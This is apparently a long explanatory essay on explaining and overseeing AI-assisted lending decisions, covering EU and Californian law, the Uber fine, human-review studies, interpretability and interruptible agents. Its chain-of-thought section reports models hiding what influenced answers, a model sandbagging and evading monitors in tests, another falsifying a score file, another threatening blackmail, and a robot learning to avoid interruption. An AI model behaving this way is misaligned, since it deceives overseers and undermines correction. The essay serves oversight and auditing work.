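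Most of that information would help justify the lender's use of the model, but only the data and the route to a human reviewer would help an applicant with a false record. A plausible explanation from the model itself may also misdescribe how it treated her data, and such an explanation would not satisfy the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. A lender could more easily follow the Court's suggestion and tell her how different data would have changed the result, because it can rerun a language model on altered files, as the auditor did. The Dutch authority might not find this sufficient, since its draft treats such comparisons as incomplete. Several pages of free text can also be altered in far more ways than three features.

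### Reading the text before the answer

Many current models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before giving the final answer. This text can influence the answer, so it might reveal what led to a recommendation. A loan officer could read it alongside the recommendation, and the lender could send it to the applicant.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for a new question too, but their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds.

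Turpin and colleagues had to prompt their models to reason step by step. In 2025 Anthropic tested models trained to do so and published the results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning included the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. At Claude's rate, if an irrelevant note changed the recommendation for 100 loan applicants, the written reasoning for 75 of them would not mention the note. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

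Other studies show how much the result depends on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites one that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but that study used only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. It also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that its text acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A good result with one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence that the text would mention an applicant's place of birth.

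Researchers also test a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on what they changed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work of this kind. Emmons and colleagues, for example, found that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep generating reasoning long after the answer is fixed. A model may be able to recommend refusing a loan based on a short file without writing out any reasoning, in which case any reasoning it does write could have little effect on the recommendation.

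A lender can't rely on asking the model whether its reasoning text influenced its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examined cases where the reasoning text did influence the answer, and the models' replies did not acknowledge it.

Chains of thought may be less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The findings make Astra's chain of thought a weaker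 basis for an audit, though they are not evidence that it would conceal why it recommended refusing a loan. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

An applicant can learn more from what the text includes than from what it omits. She has good reason to demand a review if it mentions her place of birth, but her place of birth may have counted against her even if the text doesn't mention it.

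### Examining the computation

Research on model internals examines a model's computation directly instead of relying on the model's explanations of itself. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers until it can calculate the next word. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept, such as a country or an animal. They call such a pattern a feature, which is different from a feature in a loan file.

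In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way of finding such patterns, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They find a pattern and change it as follows:

1. They run the model on a thousand texts and calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later on.
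2. They average these effects, which shows what the activations tend to make the model output in general and not just in one sentence.
3. They run the model on the text they want to examine and record the activations at that layer.
4. They combine the recorded activations with the average effects to get a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are a rough description of what the activations represent.
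5. They replace the pattern for one of these words with the pattern for another, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the output changes.

In symbols, the scores come from:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer and h_final for those at the last layer. J is the average effect of h on h_final. The function norm rescales the result. W is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

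In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answered 8. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared among the high-scoring words partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. The swap shows that the model used the pattern to reach its answer, whereas a high score alone could have been a by-product of the computation.

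An auditor could use the same method on a lending model. Suppose "foreign" scores highly while the model processes an applicant's letter, and replacing it with "local" changes the recommendation from refusal to approval. That would be evidence of discrimination even if the applicant's file had no entry for nationality or place of birth. Changing the file's entries one at a time could miss this, because the model might infer the applicant's background from the letter's writing style.

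Anthropic has used the method to look for other kinds of misconduct. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified the results in a score file, and "manipulation" scored highly as it entered the figures. In another test, an invented scenario gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive. The model never did so, but "fake" and "fictional" were among the high-scoring words. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. A lending model audited with made-up applicants may likewise treat them differently from real ones. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest lender could arrange this deliberately, but it might also happen unintentionally.

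A model can have a problem even if the lens finds no suspicious pattern. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of a word), and its results for roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Anthropic reports that the patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A lending model could similarly respond to an applicant's background in ways the lens doesn't reveal.

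The research also suggests that language models can partly explain themselves. When researchers asked Claude to pick a sport without naming it, then replaced its internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model reported rugby. This means at least some of its reports about itself depend on its internal state. But much of its computation lies outside the patterns it can report, and an applicant who is refused can't know whether the model is able to report the cause.

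Developers and auditors can use this method now if they have access to a model's activations. Anthropic has published the code and helped set up a demonstration on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open-weight model. A lender that pays to use a closed model over the internet usually receives only the model's output, so the lender depends on the developer to examine its activations.

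An applicant can benefit from this research only if somebody translates the results for her. The words in a list such as "threat, fake, leverage" are labels for patterns of numbers, but she could easily mistake them for accusations. A translated finding might read: "An independent auditor found that our model treats applicants differently if their letters suggest that they were born abroad. You can ask an employee to decide your application without the model." To write this, the translator has to know how strong the auditor's evidence is and what the applicant can do about the finding. The finding would mainly concern whether the lender should use the model at all. The applicant would still need to see her own record to discover that it wrongly lists a missed payment.

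Paterakis and colleagues propose a language-model agent that runs explanation tools and rewords the results for professional users. The content would come from the tools, which avoids the problem in the square-root example, but the agent could still introduce errors when rewording the results. A lender that adapted the agent for applicants would have to check its wording against the tools' results.

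### Whether fluent explanations help

People seem to gain more confidence than understanding from a model's explanations of itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Each prediction was yes or no, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

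*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for people making decisions with AI predictions. Explanations from a language model made them rely on the predictions more, but did not meaningfully improve their average accuracy or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. They also became worse at judging when to rely on a prediction. Persuasive explanations made decisions slower and their timing less predictable, which matters to a caseworker with a long queue.

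*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more favourable result, using questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. All participants saw an AI's answer, and some also received further support.

| Support | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer with predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
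| Answer with a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

The AI alone was right 60% of the time. With the language model's explanations, participants agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Agreeing with correct answers therefore contributed about 53.5 percentage points to their accuracy, and correcting mistakes contributed another 19. The explanations helped with both. Participants also rated these explanations highest for clarity, trust and perceived understanding, so in this experiment the ratings matched actual performance.

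The LSAT result doesn't contradict the Dutch authority, because participants had to judge whether an answer was right, not how the system had produced it. An LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so participants could check each explanation against the question. A refused applicant can likewise check a statement about her bank records against the records themselves, but she has no similar way to check a claim about how likely people like her are to repay.

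What people already know also matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated how familiar they were with each problem. Those who knew the answer did best when they saw only the AI's solution. Those who were unsure whether they could solve the problem seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation. Describing an answer's strengths and weaknesses reduced this risk, even for lay people. A lender could do this by writing, "Our records show a missed payment, but the information comes from one company and we have not checked it."

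A conversation lets people ask about what they didn't understand, but they may not know that they have misunderstood something. In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants answered questions using three types of AI explanation and described their reasoning. They then asked a conversational system about one explanation. The system gave further explanations but didn't point out when the original explanation didn't support a conclusion that a participant had drawn earlier. The interviews were an early test of a tool for correcting such conclusions. Given the overconfidence that Xuan and colleagues observed, the people who most need a correction may be the least likely to ask for one.

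Suppose the loan applicant wrongly concludes that the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, and asks its chatbot how long the record will stay on file. Answering only that question would leave her mistake uncorrected, so the chatbot should also tell her that with six years in her job she would have qualified despite the missed payment. If she asks what she would score with an income of 3,000 euros, software should calculate the answer, 40, from the point rules, and the language model should only put it into words. If she asks why she loses 40 points for a missed payment and the lender has supplied no reason, the chatbot should say so and not make one up. The lender could test the chatbot in the same way as its written notice.

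## Human intervention at each step of a decision

A chatbot can tell the refused applicant that her record shows a missed payment, but she needs a person to accept her bank statement and change the outcome. Meaningful human intervention is review by someone with the information, time and authority to make that change. Suppose a loan officer at the hypothetical lender sees "28, refuse" on a screen and has to click to confirm. That click isn't meaningful intervention if the officer can't open the applicant's file or needs a manager's permission to disagree.

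Lack of time has the same effect. An officer who handles 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If comparing a missed payment with a bank statement takes fifteen minutes, the officer could do this for at most 32 applicants and would have no time for the other 88.

### Four legal tests

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision if a person meaningfully reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. For some automated decisions, the article gives people the right to demand human review afterwards. A lender therefore has a reason to claim that its staff review every recommendation, because it then avoids the article's restrictions and the explanation that the Court of Justice requires for automated decisions.

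European regulators have tried to prevent empty claims of human oversight. Their joint guidelines say oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this distinction in a case that drivers brought against Uber and Ola Cabs. It ruled on 4 April 2023, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber argued that its employees had checked the algorithms' decisions. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the court found that these checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. A lower court had accepted the same checks as human review. TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant ‘meaningful human review’ exists following fresh calls* reports that Uber still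 maintained after the appeal ruling that the checks were meaningful. Because two courts disagreed about the same checks, the word "meaningful" alone gives a lender little guidance.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. The guidance covers people, technology, design, process and governance (Digital Government, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*, 2025). Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, and must know enough about AI to do so (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). The interface should discourage them from simply accepting the output, and organisations must plan when the review happens. The authority warns in its press release, *Better decision-making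 with AI* (2025), that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome.

The March draft gives examples of errors a reviewer might notice. An algorithm may treat an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. It may misinterpret an empty address field when the person's address is protected, or rate a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he arrived late after seeing the dentist. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated.

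In another of the draft's examples, an insurance intermediary instructs its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. The reviewers may have the file, enough time and formal authority, but they aren't free to use them. DLA Piper therefore lists independence among a reviewer's needs.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts with the system. Developers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

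- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

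Under California's privacy regulations, a decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on this analysis. If any of these is missing, the business must treat the technology as having replaced human decision-making.

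The tests can give different results for the same employee. Suppose the loan officer has good training and full authority to override, but confirms every refusal after looking only at the score. The officer isn't involved under the Californian definition because they considered no other information, and the Dutch authority would object for the same reason. The system might still comply with Article 14, which mainly concerns what overseers are able to do. The Californian definition is the easiest to apply to a single refusal, because an auditor can ask what the officer looked at. However, it sets no minimum review time, so four minutes per file could satisfy it.

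### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for making fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling them enough about these decisions. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. According to the authority, it deactivated a driver's account temporarily if it detected possible fraud or a low rating, and permanently if ratings stayed low. The authority said there was "no human assessment" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *When the Algorithm Fires You*).

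Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete. A person might have asked whether a road was closed before suspending a driver for a detour. The case began when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. In the Amsterdam court case, by contrast, people had reviewed the decisions, but the court considered their reviews symbolic.

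Uber rejects the decision and the size of the fine. *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) quotes a written reply in which the company argues that the authority examined policies Uber "discontinued years ago" and says that its treatment of drivers includes human reviews and a chance to appeal. Uber also told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made one permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It considers the fine disproportionate partly because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

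That number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't show how many drivers the software suspended in the whole period. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the authority has not published a total either. The two sides contradict each other about permanent deactivation. On temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, they seem to disagree more about whether a later review is good enough than about what happened. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". A driver who wins an appeal after two weeks has still had no income from the platform during that time.

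Uber has appealed, so the findings are not final. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) says that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal under the more permissive British rules, because those rules also require safeguards. EU law may also become more permissive. According to PPC Land, the European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to allow an organisation to decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

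### From data to appeal

Most of these rules concern a person who reviews an individual case, but people can also intervene before anyone applies for a loan. The table shows how this could work at the invented lender, using invented times and costs.

| Step | Who can intervene | What they must be told | What they can change | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data manager; borrowers, for their own entries | Where each entry came from and who is missing from the records | Correct entries or collect more | Minutes for one entry, months for new records |
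| Choice of target | Managers, after consulting borrowers' advocates | What the lender counts as a bad loan | The outcome the model predicts | Several weeks to retrain and test |
| Model | Developers and auditors | How often the model errs, and for whom | Features and type of model | Several weeks, perhaps some accuracy |
| Threshold | Manager responsible for risk | Expected defaults and refusals at different thresholds | The bar of 60 | None to change it; more defaults or more refusals afterwards |
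| Recommendation | Applicant, who checks her entries before scoring | The three entries and their sources | Wrong entries | A day or two |
| Case decision | Loan officer | The points, the sources and what the score leaves out | Approve, refuse or ask for more information | 15 minutes per file |
| Notice | Employee who sends it | Whether anyone has checked the record behind the refusal | Hold the letter back or add a warning | A few minutes, or a day if held back |
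| Appeal | An employee who didn't make the decision | The applicant's evidence and the reasons for the refusal | Correct the record and reverse the decision | 45 minutes; she waits for her money |
| All steps | Any officer, to halt; a manager, to restart | Patterns in complaints and overrides | Suspend some or all of the system | Decisions by hand and a longer queue |

The manager who sets the threshold probably has no training in statistics and needs an explanation as much as the applicant does. The manager needs to know how many people the lender would refuse at 50, 60 or 70 points, and how many of the approved borrowers would probably default. A chart of factor weights would not help with this choice. The lender must also tell the manager that these estimates are weakest below 60, since it has no repayment records for people it refused. To improve them, it could approve 100 applicants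 with scores between 50 and 59. If 93 repay and seven default, the lender loses money on the seven but learns that this group meets the 90% standard and that the threshold is too high.

None of this would help the applicant with 28 points. She benefits most from checking her entries before the lender calculates a score, because then nobody has to reverse a decision. Checking takes very little effort, but some people will accept a wrong entry because they assume the lender's records are right.

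Public bodies often use a score only to choose whom to investigate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that such automated selection needs no specific legislation if meaningful human intervention follows. The public body must already have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and must reassess it periodically. These checks matter because a reviewer sees only the selected cases. If software selects mostly immigrants for a fraud check, an official can treat each of them fairly without ever seeing the similar cases the software passed over.

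A loan officer can't use a score without knowing what it leaves out. A useful screen at the invented lender would show the three entries with their points, which company reported the missed payment, whether anyone has confirmed it, and that the score ignores savings. It would also let the officer correct an entry and recalculate the score. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, the organisations that responded to the Dutch consultation asked for such a function, but some doubted whether they could demand changes from the outside companies that develop their systems. A lender would have to settle this before buying the software.

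Officers should not have to do more work to disagree with the system than to agree with it, which the Austrian counsellors would have had to do. In the Dutch draft's example of a related problem, an interviewer doubts a candidate's leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the candidate a 9. The interviewer's impression is harder to defend than a number, even though the number comes only from the style of a cover letter. A lender could reduce both problems by asking officers for one sentence of reasons whether they agree or disagree.

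The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends that at least two people independently oversee high-impact decisions. The institution also needs a procedure for cases where reviewers disagree with each other or with a system's high-confidence output. A second reviewer roughly doubles the cost and helps only if the two work separately. An employee hearing an appeal may simply confirm the first officer's conclusion if it appears at the top of the page, so it is better to show the applicant's evidence first.

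### Suspending the whole system

Correcting one file at a time is a slow response to a fault that affects many people. Suppose three officers notice within a week that applicants are disputing missed payments reported by the same company. Each can correct one applicant's record, but the software continues to refuse others. The EDPS recommends giving operators "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factories where any worker may stop production. This lets them pause or halt an entire system without risking reprisals if they suspect a systemic problem.

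Suspending a system's recommendations can add a lot of work. If the hypothetical lender receives 200 applications a week and a decision takes 45 minutes by hand instead of 15, a two-week suspension adds 200 hours. The lender could instead suspend only recommendations that rely on the company's reports. If these affect 30 of the 400 applications, the extra work falls to 15 hours, and the other applicants don't have to wait.

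The AI Act requires the system to stop in a safe state. What counts as safe is clear for a machine with moving parts but less clear for a lending system, since refusing everyone harms applicants and approving everyone harms the lender. Having loan officers decide by hand is a reasonable fallback only if they still know how. An agency that pays benefits might have to continue existing payments during a halt, because a family can't wait two weeks for food money. Someone also has to review the earlier refusals, because stopping the software doesn't reverse them.

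### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers who have information and authority can still miss mistakes. Explanations can increase over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify beer and book reviews and to answer law school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People often did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

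A year later, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to oversee algorithms in ways that research suggested people couldn't do reliably. In his view, such policies can also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies shift responsibility to the staff who use it. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, present evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

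Later experiments mostly support his doubts about reviewers. In 2025, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. They knew the work, and their situation was close to the loan officer's. A reviewer sees one applicant at a time, and one refusal may look reasonable even if the system refuses women far more often than men. Finding that pattern requires statistics on many decisions.

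In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with advice from simulated AI systems, some of which were biased towards candidates of a particular race. Without advice, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With a biased system, they followed its bias up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor, so sceptical reviewers may still not judge independently.

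Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate mistakes in three of the cases. These doctors averaged about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who received correct advice. The trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone, but the course didn't enable them to correct all the mistakes.

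Some results are less discouraging. In the LSAT experiment, people who received a language model's explanations corrected nearly half of the AI's wrong answers.

Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An officer corrects 30 of these but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct ones, which is 38, so there are now 58 wrong decisions instead of 50. The officer has overridden 68 recommendations, which a manager might take as a sign of careful work. The EDPS checklist includes both override frequency and error detection as possible measures of oversight, and this example shows why a lender shouldn't use override frequency alone.

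Errors are also rarer in most real systems than in these experiments. The doctors received bad advice in half their cases, whereas the officer in this example would see one wrong recommendation in twenty and could easily stop checking. The EDPS suggests regularly inserting simulated errors and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, if this harms nobody. A suitable test would be a fictitious application that lists a missed payment, with a bank statement showing that the payment was made. The lender would learn what share of such errors its officers find, which it can't learn from real files because nobody knows how many errors they contain.

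### Making reviewers decide first

Several remedies are meant to make reviewers think before they accept a recommendation, such as having them decide before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with delaying the advice and showing it only when people pressed a button. Taken together, these measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. A lender that chose software based on its officers' preferences might therefore choose a design that does less to reduce over-reliance.

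At the invented lender, officers could first decide whether the entries are correct and whether anything important is missing. The software would show "28, refuse" only after they had confirmed the missed payment or marked it as doubtful. Officers would then be doing the part of the task that the software can't do. Asking them to guess the score first would be pointless, because the software adds up points better than they do. Officers would have to read every file, and they wouldn't have time to do that with 120 files a day, so the lender would have to hire more staff or limit the procedure to refusals.

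Organisations that responded to the Dutch consultation suggested measures such as control questions and mixed results to stop reviewers from approving recommendations out of habit. The EDPS also suggests rotating staff between tasks and periodically testing how well they decide without the system. The checklist presents these as good practice but gives no experimental results for them.

### Explaining the difference from the reviewer's own view

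Most explanations justify the system's recommendation without addressing what the reviewer already thinks. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues predicted which option a person would probably choose, then explained how the AI's choice differed from it. An officer who usually approves people with steady incomes might read: "You may be inclined to approve because of her income. Her points for income and time in the job come to 68, but the recorded missed payment takes off 40."

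The researchers tested such explanations on 628 people. Participants who received contrastive explanations became better at making the decisions on their own than those who received ordinary ones, and their accuracy with the AI's help did not suffer. This matters for review because an officer who has lost the skill to judge an application can't recognise a bad recommendation or take over when the system stops. The result isn't direct evidence that officers would catch more of the system's mistakes. If the applicant didn't miss the payment, the explanation above could even dissuade an officer who was rightly inclined to approve.

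### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues against having decision-support systems make recommendations, because a system that recommends one option and then gives reasons for it leaves people little reason to consider others. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which people consider the options themselves and the software provides evidence for and against each.

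For the loan, an officer who selected "approve" would see 48 points for income and 20 for time in the job listed in favour, and 40 points for a missed payment listed against. Next to the missed payment would be a note that the information comes from one company and that nobody has checked it. Selecting "refuse" would show the same evidence with the sides reversed. The unconfirmed record is easier to notice in this list than when the officer sees only a score of 28, because it is the only evidence for refusal.

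Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2024. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than those who received a recommendation, or an explanation without a recommendation. However, they were slightly more likely to reject good advice than those who received a recommendation. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the system is much more accurate than its reviewers, having them decide for themselves could increase the number of mistakes, as in the example with 58 wrong decisions.

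The method also depends on presenting the evidence fairly. A lender could list five weak points against an applicant and one strong point in her favour, and the longer list would look more convincing. If the officer must still refuse everyone below 60 points, the evidence cannot change those refusals. Reviewers need permission to depart from the threshold, or at least to put a decision on hold until somebody has checked the disputed record.

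### Why keep human reviewers

The fact that people miss many mistakes and add some of their own doesn't necessarily mean that a lender would do better without them. In most of these experiments the person and the AI had the same information, but a reviewer at a lender can get more. The reviewer can telephone the applicant, read a letter or ask the company that reported the missed payment, while the software can't detect that its own input is false. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, suggests that this makes a difference. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination did better when the people had been more accurate than the AI to begin with. A loan officer is unlikely to predict repayment better than a good model, but an officer who has a bank statement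 is better placed to judge whether the applicant paid in March.

This is a reason to use reviewers where they have such an advantage. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, the informative notice led to 325 appeals, which included 40 of the 50 mistakes. A random sample of 325 refusals would include only about 16 of the mistakes. Reviewing either set would take about 81 hours at 15 minutes per case. Appeals also come with evidence, so the officer knows which entry to check and has a reason to doubt it. Studies of over-reliance mostly test routine checking without such a prompt, so they may underestimate how well officers review appeals. But ten people who were wrongly refused never appealed, so the lender would still need to check a sample of the refusals that weren't appealed.

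Even if reviewers find no more errors than software would, they still have a role, because an applicant who disputes a decision needs somebody who can hear evidence the model never used and who has to answer for the result. Green's objection still applies if the officer takes the blame for a system that nobody in that position could have corrected. To address this, the EDPS recommends examining the causes of failures instead of scapegoating. It also warns that human oversight is no substitute for sound design, and that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its developers have fixed it.

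## Interruptible algorithms and agents

A loan officer can interrupt a system only if its developers built it to accept interruptions. Computer scientists use "interruptible" in two senses. In data analysis, an algorithm is interruptible if a person can correct it partway through a long run without restarting it. In AI safety, an agent is safely interruptible if stopping it doesn't teach it to avoid or seek being stopped again.

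### Correcting an algorithm while it runs

Suppose the invented lender wants to sort 10,000 earlier borrowers into ten groups, each made up of people with similar incomes, years in the job and payment records. It could use k-means, an algorithm that places ten centres among the data, assigns each borrower to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its borrowers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If an analyst notices halfway through that one company has falsely reported missed payments, she normally has to correct the data and start again.

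Graham, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Interruptible Algorithms for Human over-the-loop Analytics*, propose letting an analyst correct an algorithm while it runs. They place her "over the loop", where she can watch and step in but the algorithm never waits for her. They contrast this with two older designs. An interactive algorithm has a human in the loop. When grouping data, for example, it might stop after each round so she can decide whether to split or merge groups. This can produce better groups, but the algorithm makes no progress while she is away. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever she stops it, and the answer improves the longer it runs. She doesn't have to be there, but if she chose the wrong number of groups at the start, extra time only improves the grouping for that number.

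For Graham and colleagues, an algorithm is interruptible in some respect, such as its data or settings, if changing that part mid-run takes less work than running the whole algorithm. They measure this with an index:

index = O(A) / O(C)

O(A) describes how the algorithm's work grows with the size of the problem, and O(C) describes how the work of making the change grows. An index above 1 means the change takes less work than a rerun. The work of k-means grows with n · k · t · θ, where n is the number of data points, k the number of groups, t the number of rounds and θ the number of features per point. According to Graham and colleagues, changing one data point takes work proportional to θ, so the index is n · k · t. If the lender's run takes 50 rounds, the index is 10,000 × 10 × 50 = 5,000,000. Adding an eleventh group has the same index, but it also makes every later round slower.

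If the analyst deleted a borrower while the software was averaging a group, the result might mix old and new data. Developers therefore mark points in the code where changes can safely take effect. For k-means, the safe point is the start of each round. In the first version of the design, the algorithm pauses at such a point to process any changes people have already submitted.

The index poorly predicts how much time the analyst saves, because growth rates leave out how long each operation takes. A computer that calculates a million distances per second would finish the lender's run in about five seconds, before the analyst had noticed anything wrong. Graham and colleagues recommend their approach only for runs that last hours or days.

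The index also doesn't count the work that follows the change. Correcting one borrower's record shifts a centre, which can move other borrowers into different groups in later rounds. If the groups need ten extra rounds to settle, the computer calculates another 10 × 10,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 distances. A full rerun would take five million, so the correction reduces the work by a factor of five, not five million.

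An analyst has to understand what she is looking at to correct a run, so Graham and colleagues require a display that makes the model interpretable while it runs. Because nobody can follow millions of points, they suggest showing the overall pattern as a flowing liquid, with colour and thickness indicating the model's state and how well it is doing. They left user testing to later work. They also take seriously Pauli Miettinen's objection that people who steer an algorithm may push it towards results they already expected and miss others.

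Interruptible algorithms are intended for analysts who know the data, so lay people would benefit only indirectly. The loan applicant's score is the sum of three numbers, so nobody needs to interrupt its calculation. But training a large model can take days, and an analyst who removes one company's false records during training could spare later applicants a mistaken refusal.

*AdaLens* (2026) describes a tool with a similar purpose, which lets an analyst watch AI software work through a long data analysis and pause, rewrite or end individual lines of investigation. If she ends one that is running, the software first completes its current operation, much as k-means would continue to its next safe point.

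### When interruptions change what a machine learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Armstrong, concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Carrying is more important, so the robot should learn to go outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, and it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for working outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

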